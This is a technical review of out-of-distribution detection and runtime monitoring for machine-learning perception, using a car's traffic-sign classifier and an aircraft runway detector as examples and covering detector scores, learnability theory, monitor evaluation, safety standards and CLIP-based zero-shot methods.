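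A developer who knows which unfamiliar inputs to expect could select directions in the same way. A carmaker, for example, can photograph foreign signs and choose the directions that best separate them from European ones. But the best directions depend on the OOD data. On a small transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and on the iNaturalist plants. Directions chosen for foreign signs could likewise make the detector worse at detecting posters.

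### Doubt about the label

Scores such as the softmax measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to give. This uncertainty can be low when the input probably comes from a new source, and high when it probably doesn't.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network is often unsure which label to choose, even though the photographs are in-distribution by definition. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. A small network that they trained on cars and trucks made the opposite error, labelling dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

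Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD sets, the softmax detector had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The paper highlights the "striped" category of the Textures set, on which all the output scores performed at about chance. However, some Textures images contain familiar objects, such as the zebra that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, so some of these confident predictions may be correct, which weakens the example.

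The researchers also tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs based on image captions. The detectors missed 95% to 96% of these pairs, about the same as a detector that ignored its input, which would miss 95% because the threshold accepts 95% of familiar text. But the caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and the model may label many of the pairs correctly.

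Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs are possible in principle, but only measurement can establish how common they are. The plain softmax did fairly well on the far-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5, so unfamiliar inputs do often make a classifier less certain. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes achieve reasonable results. Label uncertainty is also useful if the alarm is meant to catch wrong labels.

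### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

Li and colleagues object to ensembles because the networks disagree less as familiar training data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They tested this by training a linear layer on fixed ImageNet features to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. They computed an approximate probability distribution over the layer's weights rather than a single set of weights. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was close to a single model's.

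This result may not carry over to deep ensembles. Enough data will usually determine the weights of a linear layer, but deep networks with many different weights can fit the familiar images equally well and still disagree on other images. Training on additional familiar images may not remove that disagreement. The networks may also agree on an unfamiliar image and all be wrong. For example, if five networks have all learned to ignore the "t", they will all read the weight limit as 30.

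Outlier exposure directly trains the network to learn other differences. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved detection on most of the sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very unlike the training outliers. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. A car's sign classifier trained this way might reject posters more reliably but misread more signs in fog.

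Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They still consider an extra class the most natural remedy, provided that its examples represent what the system will encounter. This is realistic for signs from neighbouring countries, which official catalogues list, but no catalogue covers everything else that a camera might mistake for a sign.

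Larger models trained on more varied data learn more of the differences that matter. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax missed 77% of OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a large set of internet images. A linear oracle on DINOv2's features still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Some of the gain from pretraining may come from the models having already seen the supposedly new classes. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, had much higher AUROCs than other models with similar accuracy.

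### Why plain images look familiar to an image model

A generative model of the images avoids the first premise because it is not trained to separate classes. It is trained to maximise the likelihood of the training images, which on average also brings it closer to the true distribution. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains that this made it seem reasonable to treat likelihood as a measure of similarity to the training data.

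*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports that Glow, a model that computes exact densities, assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to test images from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on. House numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 test images 3.46, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models hardly changed it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

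A normal distribution shows how this can happen. Suppose that familiar data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model fits them exactly. For any data with mean 0 and variance $v$, the average log-density under the model is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi)-\tfrac{v}{2}.$$

The average log-likelihood is −1.42 for the familiar data and −1.04 for unfamiliar data with a variance of 0.25, because the unfamiliar values lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Using an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, the researchers predicted that this lower variance would give house numbers the higher likelihood. They also confirmed that making images greyer raises their likelihood.

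Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension. This ranking would be dangerous in a car, because fog makes a sign greyer and so might make it look more familiar to the model, and the black image from a covered camera might look more familiar than any real sign.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that likelihood falls as images become more complex. In a study covering 12 datasets, adjusting the score for an estimate of complexity gave results comparable to or better than those of the best detectors of the time. Another approach is a typicality test, which flags an image if its density is far above or below the average for familiar images.

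### The same images in different coordinates

Better models would not remove the problem entirely. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density rankings depend on how the data happen to be written down, even if the model is exact. A density is an amount of probability per unit of length or volume. Stretching the scale spreads the same probability over a greater length, so the density falls. For an invertible change of coordinates $z=f(x)$ in one dimension,

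$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Let $x$ be the brightness of an image patch on a scale from 0 to 1, and let its density be $2x$, so that bright patches are more common. The system could store $x$, $x^2$ or $x^4$, which all contain the same information.

| Stored quantity | Density of a dark patch, $x=0.1$ | Density of a bright patch, $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
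| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low densities would rate the dark patch as more suspicious in the first row and the bright patch as more suspicious in the last. In the middle row it could not rank them. The patches and the 4% probability of a brightness below 0.2 are the same in every row.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for essentially any continuous distribution, changing one coordinate can give every point almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, they can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. A typicality test has the same weakness because it also relies on densities.

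Le Lan and Dinh point out that camera tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and resizing all transform an image for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection, though they largely accept that no engineer would choose coordinates to confuse a detector. In their example, which uses ordinary colour values, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and a few are a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a colour range a thousand times larger than that of the white pixels, so black and white have equal densities, and an exact density model flags only the grey.

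The more constructive reply is to compare two densities using the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, which does not depend on the coordinates because a change of scale divides both densities by the same factor. If unfamiliar patches had uniformly distributed brightness, the ratio in the example would be $1/(2x)$, which is 5 for the dark patch and 0.56 for the bright one in every row of the table. By Bayes' rule, ranking inputs by this ratio also ranks them by how likely they are to be OOD. However, the developer has to specify what unfamiliar inputs look like.

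Li and colleagues use the same ratio to show that a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. In their example, familiar values are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar values with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model centred correctly at 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags familiar values far below 0. A model wrongly centred at −3 reaches 0.92, because its score rises with $x$, as the ratio does. They found a similar effect on real features, where detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they deliberately worsened the covariance estimate used in the Mahalanobis score.

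### When detection is learnable

Whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone depends on which sources of inputs it might face. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, consider a set of situations, each with one source of familiar inputs and one source of unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk in every situation in the set.

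Let $\alpha$ be the share of OOD inputs in use, $R^{\text{in}}$ a detector's risk on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its risk on OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that the best possible risks must satisfy

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^\alpha=(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}+\alpha R^{\text{out}}$ is the overall risk and the infimum, $\inf_h$, is the lowest value that any allowed detector $h$ can approach. To see why overlap breaks this condition, suppose that both sources produce the same blurred patches, and ignore errors between familiar classes. Accepting every patch brings $R^{\text{in}}$ to zero, and flagging every patch brings $R^{\text{out}}$ to zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But no detector can do both, and the best overall risk is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The right choice depends on $\alpha$,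 which the familiar data do not reveal.

This rules out an algorithm that works for all sources. Fang and colleagues then assume that the two sources never produce the same input. Even then, detection isn't learnable in general if the available classifiers have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension). For fully connected networks, they find it learnable under this assumption only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible 32-by-32 colour images, so learnability in this sense doesn't guarantee that a realistic amount of data is enough. Their conclusions are more encouraging for far-OOD images and for a limited set of familiar sources, though they warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory to the usual evaluation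 metrics and again finds some cases where detection is learnable and others where it isn't.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) respond with a more optimistic account in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They allow the amount of data needed to vary between situations, whereas a stricter definition would require one limit for all of them. It is still not enough for the familiar and unfamiliar sources to be separate, because an unfamiliar source could fill any gap between the training examples. Detection becomes learnable if the sources are also more than a known distance $\tau$ apart, or if the density of either source cannot change too abruptly.

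For sources that are $\tau$ apart, their general procedure reduces to a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$, which accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the training set grows. However, it can require an enormous amount of data. In $n$ dimensions, a cube with sides of $10\tau$ contains $10^n$ smaller cubes with sides of $\tau$, and if familiar data filled the large cube, the training set would need examples throughout it.

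Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks often have this kind of separation. However, the separation can depend on the representation. The "30t" sign and a 30 speed-limit sign may be far apart as images, but if the classifier does not use the "t", the features it computes for them can be closer together than those of two ordinary speed-limit signs.

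## What a monitor should catch: unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs or unsuitable conditions

A monitor runs beside a machine-learning component and can reject its output or trigger a fallback. It can check for unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs or unsuitable conditions. These often occur together, but a monitor that reliably detects one may be poor at detecting the others. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the classifier's mistakes on familiar signs and reject foggy signs that the classifier had read correctly. It might also fail to detect that the car had left its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developer designed the system, such as particular roads, weather and speeds.

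### Eight signs on one diagram

Hodge and colleagues draw the ODD as a region inside the world of possible inputs. For a car that could drive anywhere, the ODD would be the whole world. The region the model has learned approximates the ODD but doesn't fill it. The uncovered part usually reflects a lack of training data. The learned region also has gaps where training failed. For example, a developer who tunes training for the best overall score may end up with a model that never learned one particular sign. More images may help with the uncovered part, while a gap may require a different model or training method.

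The diagram shows where errors are likely, but not whether a particular answer is right. Suppose the sign classifier's ODD covers European motorways and country roads with at least 100 metres of visibility, and its training images also include town streets. The last column lists the alarms that would sound if the car had a perfect monitor for each target.

| Sign and answer | Place in the diagram | Alarms |
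|---|---|---|
| Clear 50 sign on a country road, read as 50 | Learned region | None |
| Ordinary 30 sign on a country road, read as 80 | Gap in the learned region | Wrong output |
| 50 sign in light fog, unlike any training image, read as 50 | ODD, not learned | Unfamiliar input |
| "30t" weight-limit sign, read as a speed limit of 30 | ODD, not learned | Unfamiliar input, wrong output |
| Clear 50 sign on a town street, read as 50 | Outside the ODD | Unsuitable conditions |
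| Ordinary 30 sign on a town street, read as 80 | Outside the ODD | Unsuitable conditions, wrong output |
| Chinese stop sign, read as "stop" | Outside the ODD | Unsuitable conditions, unfamiliar input |
| Chinese sign with no European counterpart | Outside the ODD | All three |

Hodge and colleagues count inputs in the gaps as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, even though they may look just like the training images. Other researchers call a mistake on such an input an in-distribution error.

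### Judging a monitor by the errors it removes

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real purpose is to remove wrong predictions, and that researchers should test it on that. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs that it gets right,

$$\mathcal D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. Out-of-model-scope detection means rejecting everything outside this set. The scope belongs to one particular network. Two classifiers trained on the same signs may misread different ones, so each needs its own perfect monitor, while a perfect OOD detector would be the same for both.

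The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector to find out how much one would help. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers as familiar data. They paired each dataset with three sets of new classes, three sets of altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and three kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes meant to mislead a network. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. The simulated detector used the benchmark's labels to reject every OOD image and accept every familiar one. Even on new classes, where it did best, it caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It caught a smaller share on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

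The paper's brightness results show how this happens. A ResNet-34 correctly classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images, 80.4% after a brightness change of factor 2, and 55.2% at factor 3. On an equal mix of original and factor-3 images, a perfect OOD detector would catch 88% of the errors, but 55% of its alarms would be for correctly classified images. With factor-2 images instead, it would catch 76% of the errors, and 80% of its alarms would be for correctly classified images.

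The figure for new classes would be much lower on the road, where unfamiliar inputs are rarer than in a benchmark. If a share $\pi$ of inputs belongs to new classes and the classifier misreads a share $e$ of the rest, a perfect detector of new classes catches

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)e}$$

of all errors. With $\pi=0.5$ and $e=0.063$, that is 94%. For a sign classifier that misreads 1% of familiar signs and meets a new class once in a thousand inputs, it is 9%.

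Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends, for example at what level of brightness. They cite earlier work showing that even ordinary test images almost never lie geometrically between the training images, because images have so many dimensions. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose a boundary.

Six real monitors also compared differently depending on whether the target was errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of feature values that the training images produce and flags anything outside it, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at finding OOD images. ReAct's advantage over plain softmax and energy was clearest when the researchers counted errors. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced errors caught against false alarms,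 which a developer would not know in advance.

They also suggest leaving the classifier's own mistakes out of the data that define normal behaviour. ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the accepted range. With such images removed, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and the share of its alarms that were justified barely changed. The small gain was consistent across scenarios.

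### Counting errors fairly

Some monitors require changing how the classifier is trained, which also changes the errors it makes. A change that makes the classifier worse may raise the monitor's AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the monitor's ability to detect errors. AURC averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all thresholds, so lower is better.

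For example, a classifier might misread one of four signs. The monitor accepts the signs one at a time, starting with the least suspicious. If the misread sign comes last, the error rates among the signs accepted so far are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average 6.25%. If it comes third, they are 0, 0, 33% and 25%, which average 14.6%. If the classifier read all four signs correctly, the average would be zero in any order.

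ConfidNet is added to a classifier and learns to predict the probability of the correct class. It had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout for finding errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 Monte Carlo dropout had the lower, and therefore better, AURC, at 6.7% against 7.3% for ConfidNet.

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on familiar images, corrupted images, new classes and new sub-classes, such as an unseen breed of a known animal. No method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. These are the AURCs for two scores on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

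| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New sub-classes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis did better than the softmax on two of the three sets of new classes, but its AURC on new sub-classes was more than twice as high. The Austrian version of a German sign is similar to a new sub-class, since the correct label is still one the classifier can assign. A car would probably meet more signs like this than signs from wholly new classes.

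Rounding can also make the softmax look worse than it is. Many top probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, which erases their ranking. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AUROC for finding errors was 85.9% with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit ones. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this affects other published comparisons that use the softmax on transformers.

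### Why unfamiliarity can still matter

Guérin and colleagues note that errors are easy to count on a labelled dataset. On the road, a car has no label to show that it has misread a sign, and developers have no labelled errors to test with for a kind of input that has never occurred before. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can work before such labels exist. Jaeger and colleagues accept outlier labels for tasks that have no classifier or no labelled data, but not as a substitute for counting errors where a classifier exists.

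A correct answer on an unfamiliar input may also be luck. If the classifier reads its first five signs correctly in a new kind of fog, its true error rate there could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. An alarm might therefore be reasonable despite the five correct answers, and the developer could use the recorded images to decide what to label next.

The kind of change also affects what the system should do after an alarm. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note that when an object belongs to no known class, the fallback should not depend on better estimating its label. When a camera is noisy, switching to a backup sensor or cleaning up the image may be enough. They agree that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, but want tests to include every threat the safety analysis identifies, because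 a monitor may catch errors well under one threat and badly under another. For the car, this would mean separately reporting the errors caught in fog, on foreign signs and on ordinary signs.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a separate monitor for each target and test all three on software that finds the runway in a camera image. They classify monitors by the data each one uses. An ODD monitor checks rules about the operating conditions, often with other sensors. An OOD monitor uses only the input and data about it. A monitor that uses the model's internal features or output is an out-of-model-scope monitor, because an anomaly there may come from the image or from how the network processed it. By this definition, most "OOD detectors" in the literature, including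 those based on Mahalanobis distance, energy or softmax scores, are out-of-model-scope monitors.

The ODD is a cone of normal approaches, with limits on distance, path angles and the aircraft's attitude. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images in the public training set lay within these limits, so familiar images often fall outside the ODD. The researchers removed the images outside the limits and fine-tuned a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on images of 22 runways, using images of five more runways for validation.

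The ODD monitor checked position and attitude against the cone. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged extreme values. The model-scope monitor was a version of Outside-the-Box, fitted only to correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. Errors occurred on 20.2% of the images.

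All figures in this table are percentages of the whole test set. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows the errors that a monitor would catch on average if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
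| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the three monitors removed 48% of the errors, a result that Dario and colleagues emphasise, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images, compared with 20.2% of all images without any monitor. The ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better, catching nearly twice as many as random rejection would. The gains from combining the monitors were almost additive, which the researchers see as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But three monitors that caught errors independently, at the same individual rates, would together have caught 51%, so the observed 48% doesn't show that they specialise in different errors.

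In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the images in five ways at three levels of severity. These are four of the 15 results, again as percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Model errors | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct results rejected | Model scope: errors caught | Model scope: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, light | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
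| Noise, light | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

With light noise, the model-scope monitor missed most of the errors and the OOD monitor caught all of them, which supports the case for detecting unfamiliar inputs. But the OOD monitor caught them by rejecting 99.8% of the images, so it detected the noise without distinguishing the images that the model got wrong. With medium frosted blur, it rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same as the 19.1% without corruption, although the model's error rate had nearly doubled. The four image properties it uses evidently did not capture this change.

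Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates under corruption because such conditions are rare, but they conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use. Their reason for accepting high rejection rates is easier to accept for a broken camera than for fog, which is a normal part of flying and driving. The test used simulated corruptions and treated each image separately, whereas during a landing a monitor could compare successive frames.

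### From "light rain" to pixels

Some operating limits are easy to check. An industrial robot must not hit a person, for example, so a monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues contrast this with emergency braking in a car. A laser can't tell a pedestrian from another vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. Camera images contain the difference, but no simple rule can extract it from raw pixel values.

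A developer might limit a system to light rain, defined as up to 2.5 millimetres of water per hour, but the camera image also depends on the car's speed, the light, the wipers and the spray from a lorry ahead. A single drop on the lens can hide a sign even when the rain is well within the limit, and a nearby sign may still be readable in heavy rain. A rain sensor can check whether rainfall is within the limit, but not how the rain has affected the image. A learned rain detector can assess the image, but it may also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

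The landing study had this problem. Its written ODD requires clear daylight and excludes fog and rain, but the dataset had no weather records, so the ODD monitor checked only position and attitude. The OOD monitor had to detect simulated fog instead.

One response is to define the ODD in terms of the data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for aviation, whereas developers of self-driving cars use scenarios. For images, a developer could add limits on brightness or contrast. Such limits are easy to check, but the frosted-blur result shows that an image can stay within them and still cause a wrong output.

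The number of possible combinations of operating conditions is a further difficulty. Current European aviation guidance requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Ten parameters with five levels each already give 9.8 million combinations, and a few images of each would not show everything a camera might record under those conditions.

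### What standards and guidance ask for

Torens and Gupta (2025) summarise certification guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), under which developers must supervise the environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training distribution. This covers unsuitable conditions and unfamiliar inputs. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators also ask how an operator detects and manages declining performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment, which would cover wrong outputs as well.

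Much of this is not yet binding. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and stated that it was not definitive guidance. Proposed Issue 03, published in June 2026 with comments due by 12 August, extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA began formal rulemaking separately in November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, which contains detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026.

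The aviation industry is also preparing its own standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The joint working group was still writing it when Issue 02 appeared.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a sign in low sun. Manufacturers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and keep monitoring vehicles after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and includes measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard exists.

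## Detectors built on large pretrained models

If a classifier was trained only on European signs, an engineer can say roughly what lies outside its training data. This is much harder for CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Those images probably include Chinese traffic signs, signs in fog and advertising posters, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published the collection. In the literal sense of the term, hardly anything a car's camera records would be out-of-distribution for such a model.

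Researchers therefore usually define the term by the task. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) counts an image as in-distribution if its class is on the task's list of labels, and as OOD otherwise, regardless of the model's pretraining data. For the sign reader, the list would have 43 names. A Chinese sign with no European counterpart is then OOD even if CLIP was trained on thousands of images of it. A 50 sign in fog is still in-distribution because its name is on the list.

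With this definition, a developer can move a detector to a new task by rewriting the list. But an alarm no longer means that the input is new to the model. A rare European sign might be missing from CLIP's training data and still count as in-distribution, so if a detector accepted the sign, a benchmark would count it as correct even if the model could not recognize the sign.

### From label names to a score

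CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and another that does the same for text. Training brings the embedding of each picture close to that of its own caption. Ming and colleagues use this in a method called maximum concept matching (MCM). The developer puts each label into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a stop sign" and computes the text embeddings in advance. For a new image, the system computes the image embedding and its cosine similarity $c_k$ to each label, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. A softmax turns the similarities into the score

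$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x)=1-\max_k\frac{e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{c_j/\tau}},$$

usually with the temperature $\tau$ set to 1. Here are made-up similarities for a task with three labels:

| Image | "Speed limit sign" | "Stop sign" | "Yield sign" | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.644 |
| Advertising poster | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.663 |

The poster correctly gets the higher score, but only slightly. The similarities are small compared with a temperature of 1, so the score depends, as in ODIN, on how far the best label's similarity exceeds the average. The difference is 0.067 for the stop sign and 0.010 for the poster. The narrow range of scores is harmless as long as the threshold is set correctly.

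Dropping the softmax makes detection worse for CLIP, although it often improved detection for ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet, the average FPR95 was 69.1% using the largest similarity alone and 42.7% with the softmax. Ming and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training, which does not push the correct label's score far above the others as classifier training does. An unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to every label, and the largest similarity alone does not reflect this.

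The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) calls such methods "zero-shot", meaning they use no in-distribution images in training or in operation. A developer still needs some of these images to set the threshold.

Their results depend heavily on the list of labels. MCM missed 0.3% of OOD images when the task had ten ImageNet classes, 33% with a hundred and 43% with all thousand. A longer list gives an unfamiliar image more chances to partly match a label. It also contains more labels that resemble each other, which shrinks the correct label's lead over the rest. The sign reader has only 43 labels, but they resemble each other because nearly all of them describe a small metal plate with a symbol on it.

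The paper emphasises that MCM on a larger CLIP model beat a softmax detector whose final layer was trained on ImageNet labels, with an FPR95 of 38.2% against 53.7%. However, the energy score on that same trained layer had a lower FPR95, 29.4%, so labelled images were still useful if the developer chose a suitable score.

### Adding names from outside the task

MCM can only measure how poorly an image fits the task's labels. It has no way to use the fact that a poster fits the word "advertisement" very well. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add such words. Their method, NegLabel, takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from the dictionary database WordNet, compares each with the task's labels, and keeps the 10,000 that are least similar. The score is the share of the softmax that falls on these outside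 names:

$$s_{\text{Neg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{\text{outside}}e^{c_j/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{task}}e^{c_k/\tau}+\sum_{\text{outside}}e^{c_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature is 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose the outside names are "advertisement" and "tree", and their similarities are 0.28 and 0.12 to the poster and 0.18 and 0.12 to the stop sign. The poster then scores 0.9995 and the stop sign about 0.000006.

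Jiang and colleagues also explain why many names should help. If each outside name matches a familiar image with a probability of 1% and an unfamiliar one with a probability of 2%, independently of the other names, then 100 names give expected counts of 1 and 2 matches, and chance can easily reverse their order. With 10,000 names, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only 10 and 14. Real names are not independent, since "poster", "placard" and "billboard" provide nearly the same evidence, and later additions to the list are closer to the task's own labels. In the experiments, FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 names to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000.

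At its best setting, NegLabel had an average AUROC of 94.2% on ImageNet, against 90.8% for MCM on the same CLIP model. For traffic signs, however, its selection rule would probably leave out "weight limit sign" because the name is so close to "speed limit sign", and the "30t" sign would then have no better match than the wrong label. A developer who knows about weight limits can add the name by hand, which amounts to the extra class that Li and colleagues recommend.

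Outside names can also cause false alarms. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (Ding, 2024) reports that a simple version of the idea was ineffective because raw lists contain synonyms of the task's labels. *NegRefine* (2025) reports that CLIP also tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones. If the task has the label "warning sign" and the outside list contains "deer crossing", the detector may reject an ordinary warning sign. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that outside names brought no improvement with a very large CLIP model. *NegAS* (2026) has a language model propose the names and applies them to finding objects in whole scenes, which is closer to what a car has to do.

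### ImageNet-X and two harder relatives

Most of these methods now score above 90% on the usual test, which combines ImageNet with images of plants, textures or scenes. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built three harder tests. For ImageNet-X, they used WordNet to sort the thousand ImageNet classes into 558 groups of close relatives, then split the groups so that 500 classes were familiar and 500 were OOD. For example, Dalmatians are familiar and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. All the images come from one dataset.

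ImageNet-FS-X adds newly collected, restyled and corrupted images of both halves. This fixes a weakness of earlier full-spectrum tests, which changed only the familiar images. The third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses images from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and satellites (FMoW). The images are classified by animal species or type of land use, and their appearance changes with the camera's location or the year.

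The researchers tested nine methods based on CLIP. The table below gives AUROCs. CLIPN also compares each image with negated labels. CoOp learns the wording around the labels from 16 images per class, and NegPrompt learns negative wordings as well. The "usual" sets are plants, textures and OpenImage-O, and the "hard" sets are SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Method | Usual sets | Hard sets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
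|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
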